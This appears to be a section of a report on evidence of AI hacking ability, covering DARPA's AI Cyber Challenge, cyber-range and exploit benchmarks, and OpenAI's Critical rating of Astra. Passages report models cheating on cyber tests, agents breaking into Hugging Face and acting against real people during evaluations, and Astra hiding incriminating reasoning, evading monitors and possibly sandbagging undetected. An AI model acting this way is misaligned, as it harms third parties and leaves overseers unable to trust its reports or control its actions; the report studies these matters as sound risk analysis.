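The 48 scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 tasks, a system had to search an entire project. In the other 32, it also received a recent change to the code and had to look for flaws that the change had introduced. The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of these by hand, using old flaws as models, so that the language models couldn't have seen them in training. Some tasks had no planted flaws, so a system could score only by finding a real one.

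The systems could earn points in four ways:

- up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability
- up to 6 for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working
- up to 1 for judging whether an automated warning about the code was genuine
- up to 7 for correctly linking the evidence about one flaw, with a penalty of up to 7 for a wrong link

Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and a system that was often wrong lost part of its score.

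Carney writes in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* that a proof of vulnerability needed only to reproduce a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reports that contestants did not have to write an exploit. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, thought this was fortunate. His company's research for AISI had found that the models of the time were good at writing patches but much worse at writing exploits.

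The contest therefore tested autonomy on only part of the attack chain, up to the second of the four rungs from a suspected flaw to an exploit chain. Even there, the systems had some help, because each scored project came with harnesses, small programs that feed an input directly to one part of the software. A system therefore didn't have to work out how an outsider might reach that part. Zhang and colleagues list automatic harness building as something for future contests to test.

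The scoring also favoured defence. Only about a fifth of the winner's points came from proofs of vulnerability, the work most useful to an attacker, so the final ranking is a poor guide to which system would have helped attackers most.

### How many flaws the systems found

Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, first announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%, and patched 43, or 61%. The organisers later established that there were only 63, the number Zhang and colleagues also use. The systems' totals for flaws found and patched stayed the same, so the rates rose to 86% and 68%.

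The systems patched 68% of all 63 flaws and about 80% of the 54 they found. One sentence in DARPA's corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), wrongly presents the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

These totals combine the results of seven systems. *PatchIsland* reports that the winner, Team Atlanta (a group of universities and Samsung Research), submitted 43 correct proofs and that its software patched 31 of those flaws. A defender or attacker with only one of the systems would have found fewer flaws than the combined total.

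At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The improvement was large, but the two rounds are not directly comparable. The semifinal used different projects and gave credit for a patch only if the same system had also proved the flaw existed, which held back systems better at patching than at searching.

The systems also found zero-days, real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, of which the systems had patched 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. Neither explains the difference, but DARPA published its count at the end of the contest, while it was still reporting the flaws to the projects. Zhang and colleagues later worked from the full competition database.

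Most of these 25 zero-day flaws made a program run out of memory, exhaust another resource or stop. An attacker might use such a flaw to put a service out of action, but would need much more to take control of it. All 25 would have counted equally under a threshold based on newly found flaws, but none would have counted under one that required working exploits.

### What a success cost

DARPA also announced a cost of about $152 per successful task. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported this as the average cost of finding and patching a flaw, but Carney's slides define a success as any one of the four kinds of result. So a system that proved a flaw, patched it and linked the two counted as having three successes.

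The figure of $152 per success may also include duplicates. One system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at that price. But the submission figures in the study by Zhang and colleagues add up to only about 430 distinct correct results, or a little over $800 each.

The work was cheap even at the higher figure. Theori, the American and South Korean company that came third, spent about $32,000 and produced 34 correct proofs, which is less than $1,000 per proof even if all of the spending is counted toward the proofs. These figures exclude the cost of the engineers who spent up to two years building the systems. A group starting from nothing would have to pay that cost too, but someone who already has such a system would pay only to run it.

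The language models inside these systems included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all released before the first model that OpenAI treated as High. With the right software around them, they helped find dozens of flaws without supervision. A system that produces crashes but no exploits would arguably fall short of High, so OpenAI didn't necessarily misjudge its models. But a company that tests a model without this supporting software may underestimate what a well-equipped team can do with it.

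### Which flaws were hard to find

Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with ordinary fuzzing, a form of automated random testing that needs no AI. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it fail. They ran the fuzzing on the parts of the software that contained planted flaws, for up to six hours at a time, and repeated the experiment three times.

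Fuzzing did far better in C, where it found 30 of 40 flaws, than in Java, where it found 4 of 23. The Java programs often accepted only inputs with a complicated structure, which random changes tend to break. The experiment was easier than the contest, because the researchers ran the fuzzer only where they knew a flaw existed and did not have to share the machines with other work.

The seven systems together found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues mostly credit the language models, which were the teams' main addition to ordinary fuzzing. The models could read the code, work out what kind of file or message a program expected, and construct an input that met a series of conditions.

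In 15 of those 22 cases, the system had a code change that pointed to the right place. Systems found only seven of the flaws by searching a whole project. So the models' advantage was greatest when something had already narrowed the search.

Attackers often get a similar pointer when a software maker publishes a fix, because the change shows roughly where the old flaw was. Many organisations take weeks to install the fix, and their systems remain vulnerable until they do. The contest did not test this directly, since its code changes introduced flaws rather than removing them. But the skill is similar, so the results suggest that models of 2025 could already speed up the first part of exploiting known vulnerabilities, though a person would still have had to turn the crash into an exploit.

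The seven systems all missed the same nine planted flaws. By the study's figures, ordinary fuzzing could find two of them, but nothing in the study found the other seven. Two of those seven lay behind several cryptographic or similar transformations. To trigger such a flaw, a system must supply an input that produces the right result after every transformation, and the models' small errors accumulated. Zhang and colleagues think checking the steps with conventional tools could help.

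Most of the others were in one part of a single program, where several flaws made the software hang or run out of memory. One easily triggered flaw kept stopping the search before it could reach the deeper ones. No system tried temporarily patching that flaw to let the search continue, though a person watching might well have thought of it.

### How the systems broke down

The ranking depended more on stability over the six days than on skill. Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases of the final and finished with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. Three other systems had severe breakdowns, and the rest had smaller ones. The table uses the study's figures and excludes duplicate submissions.

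| Team | Final score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Known trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | Failed silently on one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | Scored little after the third phase |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | Scored little after the fourth phase |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | Bursts of wrong patches |
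| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | Several faults, including a wrongly set AI budget |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | Bug in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | Main scheduling machine ran out of memory |

If DARPA had scored only proofs of vulnerability, 42-b3yond-6ug would have come second, with 70.1 points to Team Atlanta's 79.6. The next four teams would have finished within seven points of one another. Six of the seven systems were therefore fairly close on the task that matters most to attackers, although their final scores ranged from 105 to 393.

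The breakdowns had mundane causes. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space once a system had prepared it for testing, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably stopped both Trail of Bits and Theori. They can't be certain, because the teams sent the organisers only some of their records. Systems also threw away valid proofs because they tried each input only once, and at least one flaw caused a crash only on the second attempt.

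In DARPA's *AIxCC* podcast (2025), Taesoo Kim, leader of the winning Team Atlanta, recalls fearing that a single faulty line of code could ruin the whole system. Six hours before the deadline, the team found a serious fault that nobody could have fixed once the deadline passed. At 5 a.m., they had to wake the people responsible for patching to fix it.

Theori also lost points through poor judgement about when to submit. It scored higher than Trail of Bits before penalties, but its many wrong submissions dropped it to third place and a prize of $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Wrong guesses in a real intrusion may alert the defenders, so a system that makes this many could find plenty of flaws and still be a bad choice for running an attack alone.

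Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system could have finished in the top three just by running ordinary fuzzing and a simple AI patching tool reliably. More advanced methods found additional flaws, but a team gained little from them once its system had stopped working.

### What a human operator could have added

A skilled operator could have cleared a full disk, restarted a machine or noticed that a system's patches were not reaching the organisers. This would have taken little time compared with the search for flaws. The rules forbade such help because the contest was meant to test what the machines could do alone.

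A little supervision can keep a system working much longer. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each hour of failing in a way it can't recover from. It would have about a 24% chance of getting through all 143 hours. If a person checked it every hour and restarted it when necessary, it would be working about 99% of the time. The person might spend only a few minutes a day on this, but the operation would no longer count as fully autonomous.

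This supports the argument that a red line at full autonomy comes too late. In 2025, a capable team could have used several of these systems to find many flaws, although most of the systems could not be trusted to run unattended for a week. A rule triggered only by reliable autonomy would not have covered those systems, even though a human could have supplied much of what they lacked.

The contest is still only indirect evidence of uplift, because it did not compare a team working with a system to a team working without one. The operators would also have needed considerable expertise. Team Atlanta had 42 members, and they had designed the machinery they would have been repairing. A beginner probably could not have repaired a crashed network of cloud machines. This evidence also concerns only flaws and patches. A team that wanted to attack someone would still have had to build the exploit,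 the step at which Brown thought the models of the time were weak.

Supporters of a line at full autonomy can instead take the breakdowns as evidence that good parts were not enough to make a good autonomous system, even with two years of work and millions of dollars in prizes. Reliable autonomy was a separate achievement, so a threshold there would have marked a real change in what machines could do.

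The difficulty of putting the parts together also limited who could use the systems afterwards. All seven teams published their code, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half a year later the systems were largely unusable outside the original teams. The winner's system needed more than 20 cloud machines and depended on a computing environment that no longer existed. Users could not easily combine a component from one system, such as the best fuzzer, with another team's patching tool. In the short term, a criminal who downloaded the winning code would have had trouble running it.

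Integration was a real obstacle in 2025, but a group of competent engineers removed much of it within months. Four teams released simpler versions of their systems or instructions for running them locally, and Trail of Bits (2025) offered a version that works on a laptop. Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, built a common platform that does not depend on the cloud. They moved Team Atlanta's system onto it and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in 8 open-source projects.

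### From the contest to live projects

After the final, DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software in real use. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million, with a limit of $10,000 per project for each team.

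These results answer one doubt about the contest, that planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones. But they are weaker evidence of autonomy, because the 83 vulnerabilities are best understood as the work of experts with very productive tools. The teams chose the projects, proposed them to DARPA and dealt with the people who maintained the software. They also had to change their systems to handle a wider range of inputs and to write reports that people could read. Trail of Bits built a new system to examine the software in medical devices, which usually comes without source code.

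Human labour has also become a constraint for those who receive reports of flaws. Chin and colleagues report that the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its reward programme for reported flaws after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Possible flaws had become easy to find, but people still had to check and repair them.

Automatic patching only partly relieves this. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Code, a general coding agent, to repair the contest's flaws, experts found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic test were wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed how the program behaved. The top two contest systems did better, but about a fifth of Trail of Bits' patches and a sixth of Team Atlanta's were wrong.

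Attackers can check their work more easily than defenders can. They don't have to persuade a maintainer, preserve every function of the program or repair anything. It's also fairly clear whether an exploit worked, because the attacker either gains control or doesn't. Defenders might therefore need human reviewers for longer than attackers need human helpers, although attackers risk discovery when they try things on a live target.

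Defenders have also been slow to use the tools. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others couldn't get permission. The code is public, so attackers can adopt it without anyone's approval.

### What newer models have changed

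Newer models have reduced the need for elaborate systems like those of 2025. Team Atlanta concluded from the contest, in *AIxCC Final and Team Atlanta*, that conventional tools remained essential alongside AI. By 2026, however, general-purpose models could find serious flaws with much simpler software around them. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make the next generation of systems simpler and more autonomous, but they still see a role for conventional tools because models make things up and behave inconsistently.

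This ability is also no longer confined to models that companies withhold. Schneier (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that AISI found GPT-5.5, which was generally available, comparable to Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities. He also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well, but only with more scaffolding from the person using it. As in the 2025 final, human skill made up for what the machine lacked. Restricting only the strongest models would therefore leave skilled users with a good substitute.

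The former finalists were less impressed by Mythos Preview than the public was. Nighswander called it "very cool" but said they had been living in this world for a while. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 or more on a commercial model and get only minor bugs. Both have an interest in saying so, since their companies build rival tools, and Theori sells one. But automated systems were finding flaws at scale well before Mythos Preview appeared, which fits their view.

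The bigger changes are in exploit building and reliability, which the 2025 contest left open or showed to be weak. Brown's remark about exploits is out of date, because the strongest models now build some working exploits for real software without help. Reliability has also improved, and the best models can now take over AISI's simulated networks unaided. These tests are shorter than DARPA's six-day final and don't involve dozens of projects at once, but the models still carry out long sequences of work that would probably have defeated most of the 2025 systems.

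A red line at full autonomy would have come roughly a year late for the discovery of flaws. By August 2025, automated systems could find flaws in real software at scale, though most still needed someone to keep them running. In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model had reached its Critical level. In between, skilled people could get much of the benefit from systems that remained below the line.

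## Tests of AI models: single skills against whole attacks

AI companies and government institutes mainly test a model's hacking ability by giving it one hard task, such as building an exploit for a known flaw, or by asking it to take over a whole simulated network. Models improved quickly at both during 2026, though some were much better at one than the other. OpenAI classed its model Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, mainly because Astra could find flaws and build exploits without help. Models without this rating had been building exploits and taking over weakly defended networks in tests for almost five months before that.

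### Where each test begins and ends

Every test covers only part of an attack. The table compares five, using descriptions from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), AISI, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Starting point | Success | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A known browser flaw and its fix | Up to 16 achievements, ending with running code of the model's choice | Finding the flaw, escaping the rest of the browser |
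| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Running code on the target | Finding the flaw, some defences that testers switched off |
| AISI's narrow tasks | A self-contained system with a weakness | Retrieving a hidden piece of text | Moving through a network |
| FrontierCyber | Current software or hardware and a goal | Reaching the goal, with no planted flaw | Most stages before and after the break-in |
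| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated company network | Taking over the network | Getting in, facing defenders |

Tests of one skill can show that a model has improved at a bottleneck in an attack, even if it can't do the rest. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best models scored near zero on its hardest single tasks until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. Whole intrusions still depended on people to set goals, coordinate the work and correct errors, so a test of complete attacks would have missed most of that progress.

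Tests of single skills can also overstate a model's ability to carry out a whole attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that did well at separate tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

Even the score for one skill depends on what the testers count. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym include only exploits that used the intended flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that it captured the target in 226 cases when other routes are counted too. The stricter figure is the better measure of exploit building, but the route wouldn't matter to an attacker. Many of the 898 cases may also have been impossible. The benchmark's creators estimated that 60–70% of the flaws could lead to full code execution, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). At the midpoint of that range, 157 successes would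 be 27% of the achievable cases, compared with 17% of all cases.

AISI found that five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its cyber test runs without anyone prompting them to, the news site The Decoder reported. AISI warned that this could make models look more capable than they are.

### Steps completed and attacks completed

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

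The table shows results on the company network. They come from AISI's reports and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The GPT-5.5 results come partly from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and The Decoder.

| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks, of 10 |
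|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 2, later 3 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. The first version had failed every time, but AISI noticed that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failures were weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The difference between the two versions shows that a company can test a model, find it below a threshold, and have a much stronger version soon afterwards.

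A pass-or-fail score exaggerates the difference between Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3. One never finished the attack and the other finished once, but on average they got almost equally far. Ten attempts are also too few to distinguish such models reliably. A model with a true success rate of 30% would finish one attack or none in about 15% of ten-attempt tests.

The completion rate gives little warning because it stays near zero for most of a model's improvement and then rises suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard, independent steps, and the model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at 85% of steps will finish about one attack in 180, so a test of ten attempts will probably record no completed attacks. At 93% it will finish about one in ten, and at 98% about half.

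The model with 85% reliability could be very useful to a person, because it would fail at about five of the 32 steps, and an operator who could do those five would complete the attack. Real steps differ in difficulty, and models can retry, so the numbers are only illustrative. But a developer that counts the steps its model completes will learn sooner that the model can help an operator than one that waits for it to complete a whole attack.

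The average number of steps completed can mislead too. An average of 16 might mean that every attempt got halfway, or that half the attempts finished and the rest failed immediately. A model with the second pattern would be far more dangerous without human help, so testers need both the average and the share of attempts that finished.

Why a model stopped also matters. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that such a stall may come from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to keep a long plan going. It would take an expert to make up for the lack of skill, but a moderately competent operator might be able to fix the planning problem just by reminding the model of what it had already found.

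### What more computing buys

AISI limits each run on its ranges to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models got further as they used more tokens, right up to that limit, and AISI expects further gains beyond it, especially from the newest models. A run of this size cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, so a criminal group could easily afford a larger budget than the testers used.

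On its shorter tasks, AISI sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models. It then estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

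AISI can't say by how much, because it has too few hard tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that the method stops working.

### A whole attack from a model that couldn't finish an exploit

The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, running code of its own choice, for any of the 41 flaws. The leading models reached it for 20 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated company network in one of its ten attempts.

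UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody gives it access and tells it to. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It is a real, if unreliable, example of Model A, which can attack neglected networks alone but can't break well-defended software. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 by 27 July, after which no company could monitor its use or withdraw it.

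Kimi K3 finished the range about three and a half months after AISI first reported a model doing so. A red line at end-to-end attacks on any network would have covered Kimi K3, but one that also required hardened targets, as OpenAI's Critical level does, would not have. If a government worries about attacks on targets such as small hospitals and town councils, requiring hardened targets leaves out an ability that is already available.

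### Better defences, but nobody watching

The Last Ones has weak security and a route to success that AISI planted. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has neither, but AISI reported in December 2026 that both Astra models beat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

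GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before them, failed every time. The Decoder reported that it had earlier posted the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. So near-mastery of a weak network did not carry over to a better one. One new generation then raised the completion rate from zero to 100%, and anyone tracking only complete attacks on Zero Energy would have had no warning of that jump.

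The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

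The missing security team matters because the models seem to be weak at staying hidden. In March 2026, the same centre described their attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect (cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models against some working defences and found that they left warning signals, struggled with long series of steps after a break-in, and varied greatly from one run to the next.

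Astra's results suggest that stealth has improved more slowly than other skills. In Irregular's single-task tests, Astra succeeded at every task in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks in avoiding detection, the success rate rose from 51% to 52%. Weak stealth hinders spies more than ransomware gangs. It also holds back autonomous attacks more than assisted ones, because a human team could handle the parts that need stealth and leave the exploits to the model.

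RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI has said it will add them. But realistic tests can be dangerous. In one evaluation, AISI gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

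### Mythos Preview: finding flaws and exploiting them

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview improved on earlier models much more at building exploits than at causing crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The experiment tested that component on its own, so these exploits alone could not have taken over a computer through the full browser.

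A second experiment used about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. Level 5 means full control of the program, the ability an attacker needs most. Opus 4.6 never reached it, while Mythos Preview did so ten times, all on fully patched software.

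Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar view in June 2026 after reviewing the public evidence. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the top of the older tests.

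Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough, so it looked at what happened in practice. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a better model, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding.

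The data-transfer tool curl is a useful check because its developers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. That could still save skilled people a lot of time.

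Not everyone reads the evidence this way. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, calls the discovery of unknown flaws the model's most significant advance. The Frontier Model Forum sees no sudden jump and considers recent models in line with long-term trends, but the trend it cites is for general software engineering. Performance at one stage of an attack could change suddenly even as programming ability improves on trend, because a model may need to reach a certain level before it can finish any exploits. The Firefox result looks like an example of such a change.

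Mythos Preview was also fast with known flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave it 21 flaws in the core of Windows for which Microsoft had already issued fixes. The model crashed the system with 18 of them and built eight exploits, the slowest in under six hours. An attacker with this help could therefore attack long before most organisations had installed the fix.

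Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users said the models still needed human direction. One of them, the security company Palo Alto Networks, used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to find 75 flaws, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. These accounts suggest large gains for experts and beginners, but neither account had a comparison group, and the companies chose which successes to publicise.

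### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI relied on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests when it said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had gathered more evidence by the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, which it got even at its lowest setting for reasoning effort, was the most striking score but also the least reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, says the model may have learned about some of the old flaws used in the test during training. In one task, Astra failed with the intended flaw but succeeded with a different one it recalled.

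OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test and that it could not have memorized.

The strongest evidence came from longer tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra produced these results:

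- **A browser:** After 29 hours it had a working exploit chain that escaped the browser's confinement. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and asked Astra to adapt the chain to the official release, which took another 12 hours.
- **An operating system:** Within 12 hours it found several unknown flaws and used one of them to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

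These tests come closer than any benchmark to autonomous exploitation in the narrow sense. In the browser test, the only human help was that people noticed the missing protections and set the second task. A strict reader could say that Astra needed someone to tell it that it hadn't finished, but that much help would be trivial for an attacker to give.

### Which Critical condition the evidence supports

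The evidence mainly supports OpenAI's first condition, on building zero-day exploits without human help, but not all of it. The condition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's detailed cases cover one browser and one operating system.

Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of targets, but the results leave doubt about how well defended the targets were. Astra met 86 of 226 goals on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database and in mobile devices. But its browser exploit in these tests worked with one of the main protections switched off, it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts did see one, against the official browser release. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened" or allowed different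 amounts of time.

The second condition, on new kinds of complete attack against hardened targets, had less support. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios were the closest test. Astra's average success rate on them was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completed nine of the ten at least once. These results were good evidence of progress with long operations, but not of new strategies against strong defences. Zero Energy provided better evidence in December, three months after the release, but even that range had no defenders.

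OpenAI never said which condition Astra met, since either is enough for the classification. If the framework had required both, OpenAI could have argued in September that Astra was still only High. The classification therefore depended on a rule that counts building exploits separately from running an attack, which is part of what critics of a red line at full autonomy ask for.

### What the classification triggered

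OpenAI paused work on Astra that summer partly because of the threshold and partly because of an accident that did not involve Astra. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger training runs for future versions for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Because these pauses followed the accident, they are weak evidence of what a capability threshold can achieve by itself.

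Because the model might be rated Critical, OpenAI added further controls. It isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted its files and began to monitor its reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent. OpenAI put work that didn't comply with these controls on hold. It says it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the protections.

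For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses other filters to back up these refusals and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to add more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

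Monitoring written reasoning became a weaker safeguard as the model improved. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring Astra's actions still caught most of what the reasoning left out, but not deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that hid its abilities this way. If a model did so undetected, a threshold that relies on testing would fail.

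### Seven months between High and Critical

The timeline puts the classification beside what other models could do.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Ability in tests |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases its first model treated as High | Opus 4.6, from the same month, averages half the steps on The Last Ones |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected users | Builds many browser exploits and completes whole attacks on a weak network |
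| April | GPT-5.5 appears | Completes the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 | Modestly better than Mythos Preview |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Completes the attack once in 10 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, leads on The Last Ones | Fails every attempt at the harder Zero Energy |
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | Strong internal results |
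| 1 September | OpenAI classes Astra as Critical | Zero-day exploits for a browser and an operating system |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra, with limits on cyber work | – |

Much of the help that worries critics was technically possible before August. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports, for example, that the model built a way out of a confined program using a flaw that the program's developers had fixed only 55 minutes before the test began. Users of the installed version had no realistic chance to protect themselves in that time. OpenAI still rated the model High, which was reasonable under its own rules.

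A High rating required safeguards, but testers usually switched them off. The results therefore show what the models could do without safeguards, which may be far more than a criminal could get from the public versions of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 is the exception, since its safeguards did not hinder testers.

Mythos Preview may have met OpenAI's first Critical condition in April. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user asked, and that in some set-ups it went from finding the flaw to finishing the exploit without human intervention. But AISI said at the time that it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

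The classification gave OpenAI about seven months to build safeguards in stages, but the public had much less warning. Astra was released 27 days after the August notice, and only two days after the company was sure. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a catalogued flaw in 2025, so most could not have done much in either period. The limits on Astra's cyber abilities gave them more time, as long as those limits held.

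The other source of time is the delay before similar abilities appear in models that anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI put this delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If it stayed the same, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, and one as capable as Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the delay may not stay the same after jumps in capability as large as those in April. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models like Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

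## Controlled trials: what AI adds to human attackers

Two randomised trials published in 2026 measured how much AI helps people attack computer systems. In the first, 2025 chatbots did not clearly help beginners and moderately skilled people complete whole attacks. In the second, 13 of 20 security testers with a newer AI agent reached the internal part of a network, compared with 3 of 20 without it. The agent failed to get in on its own. Neither trial measured how much AI helps the few experts who build exploits for well-defended software.

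### RAND's trial with beginners and technical users

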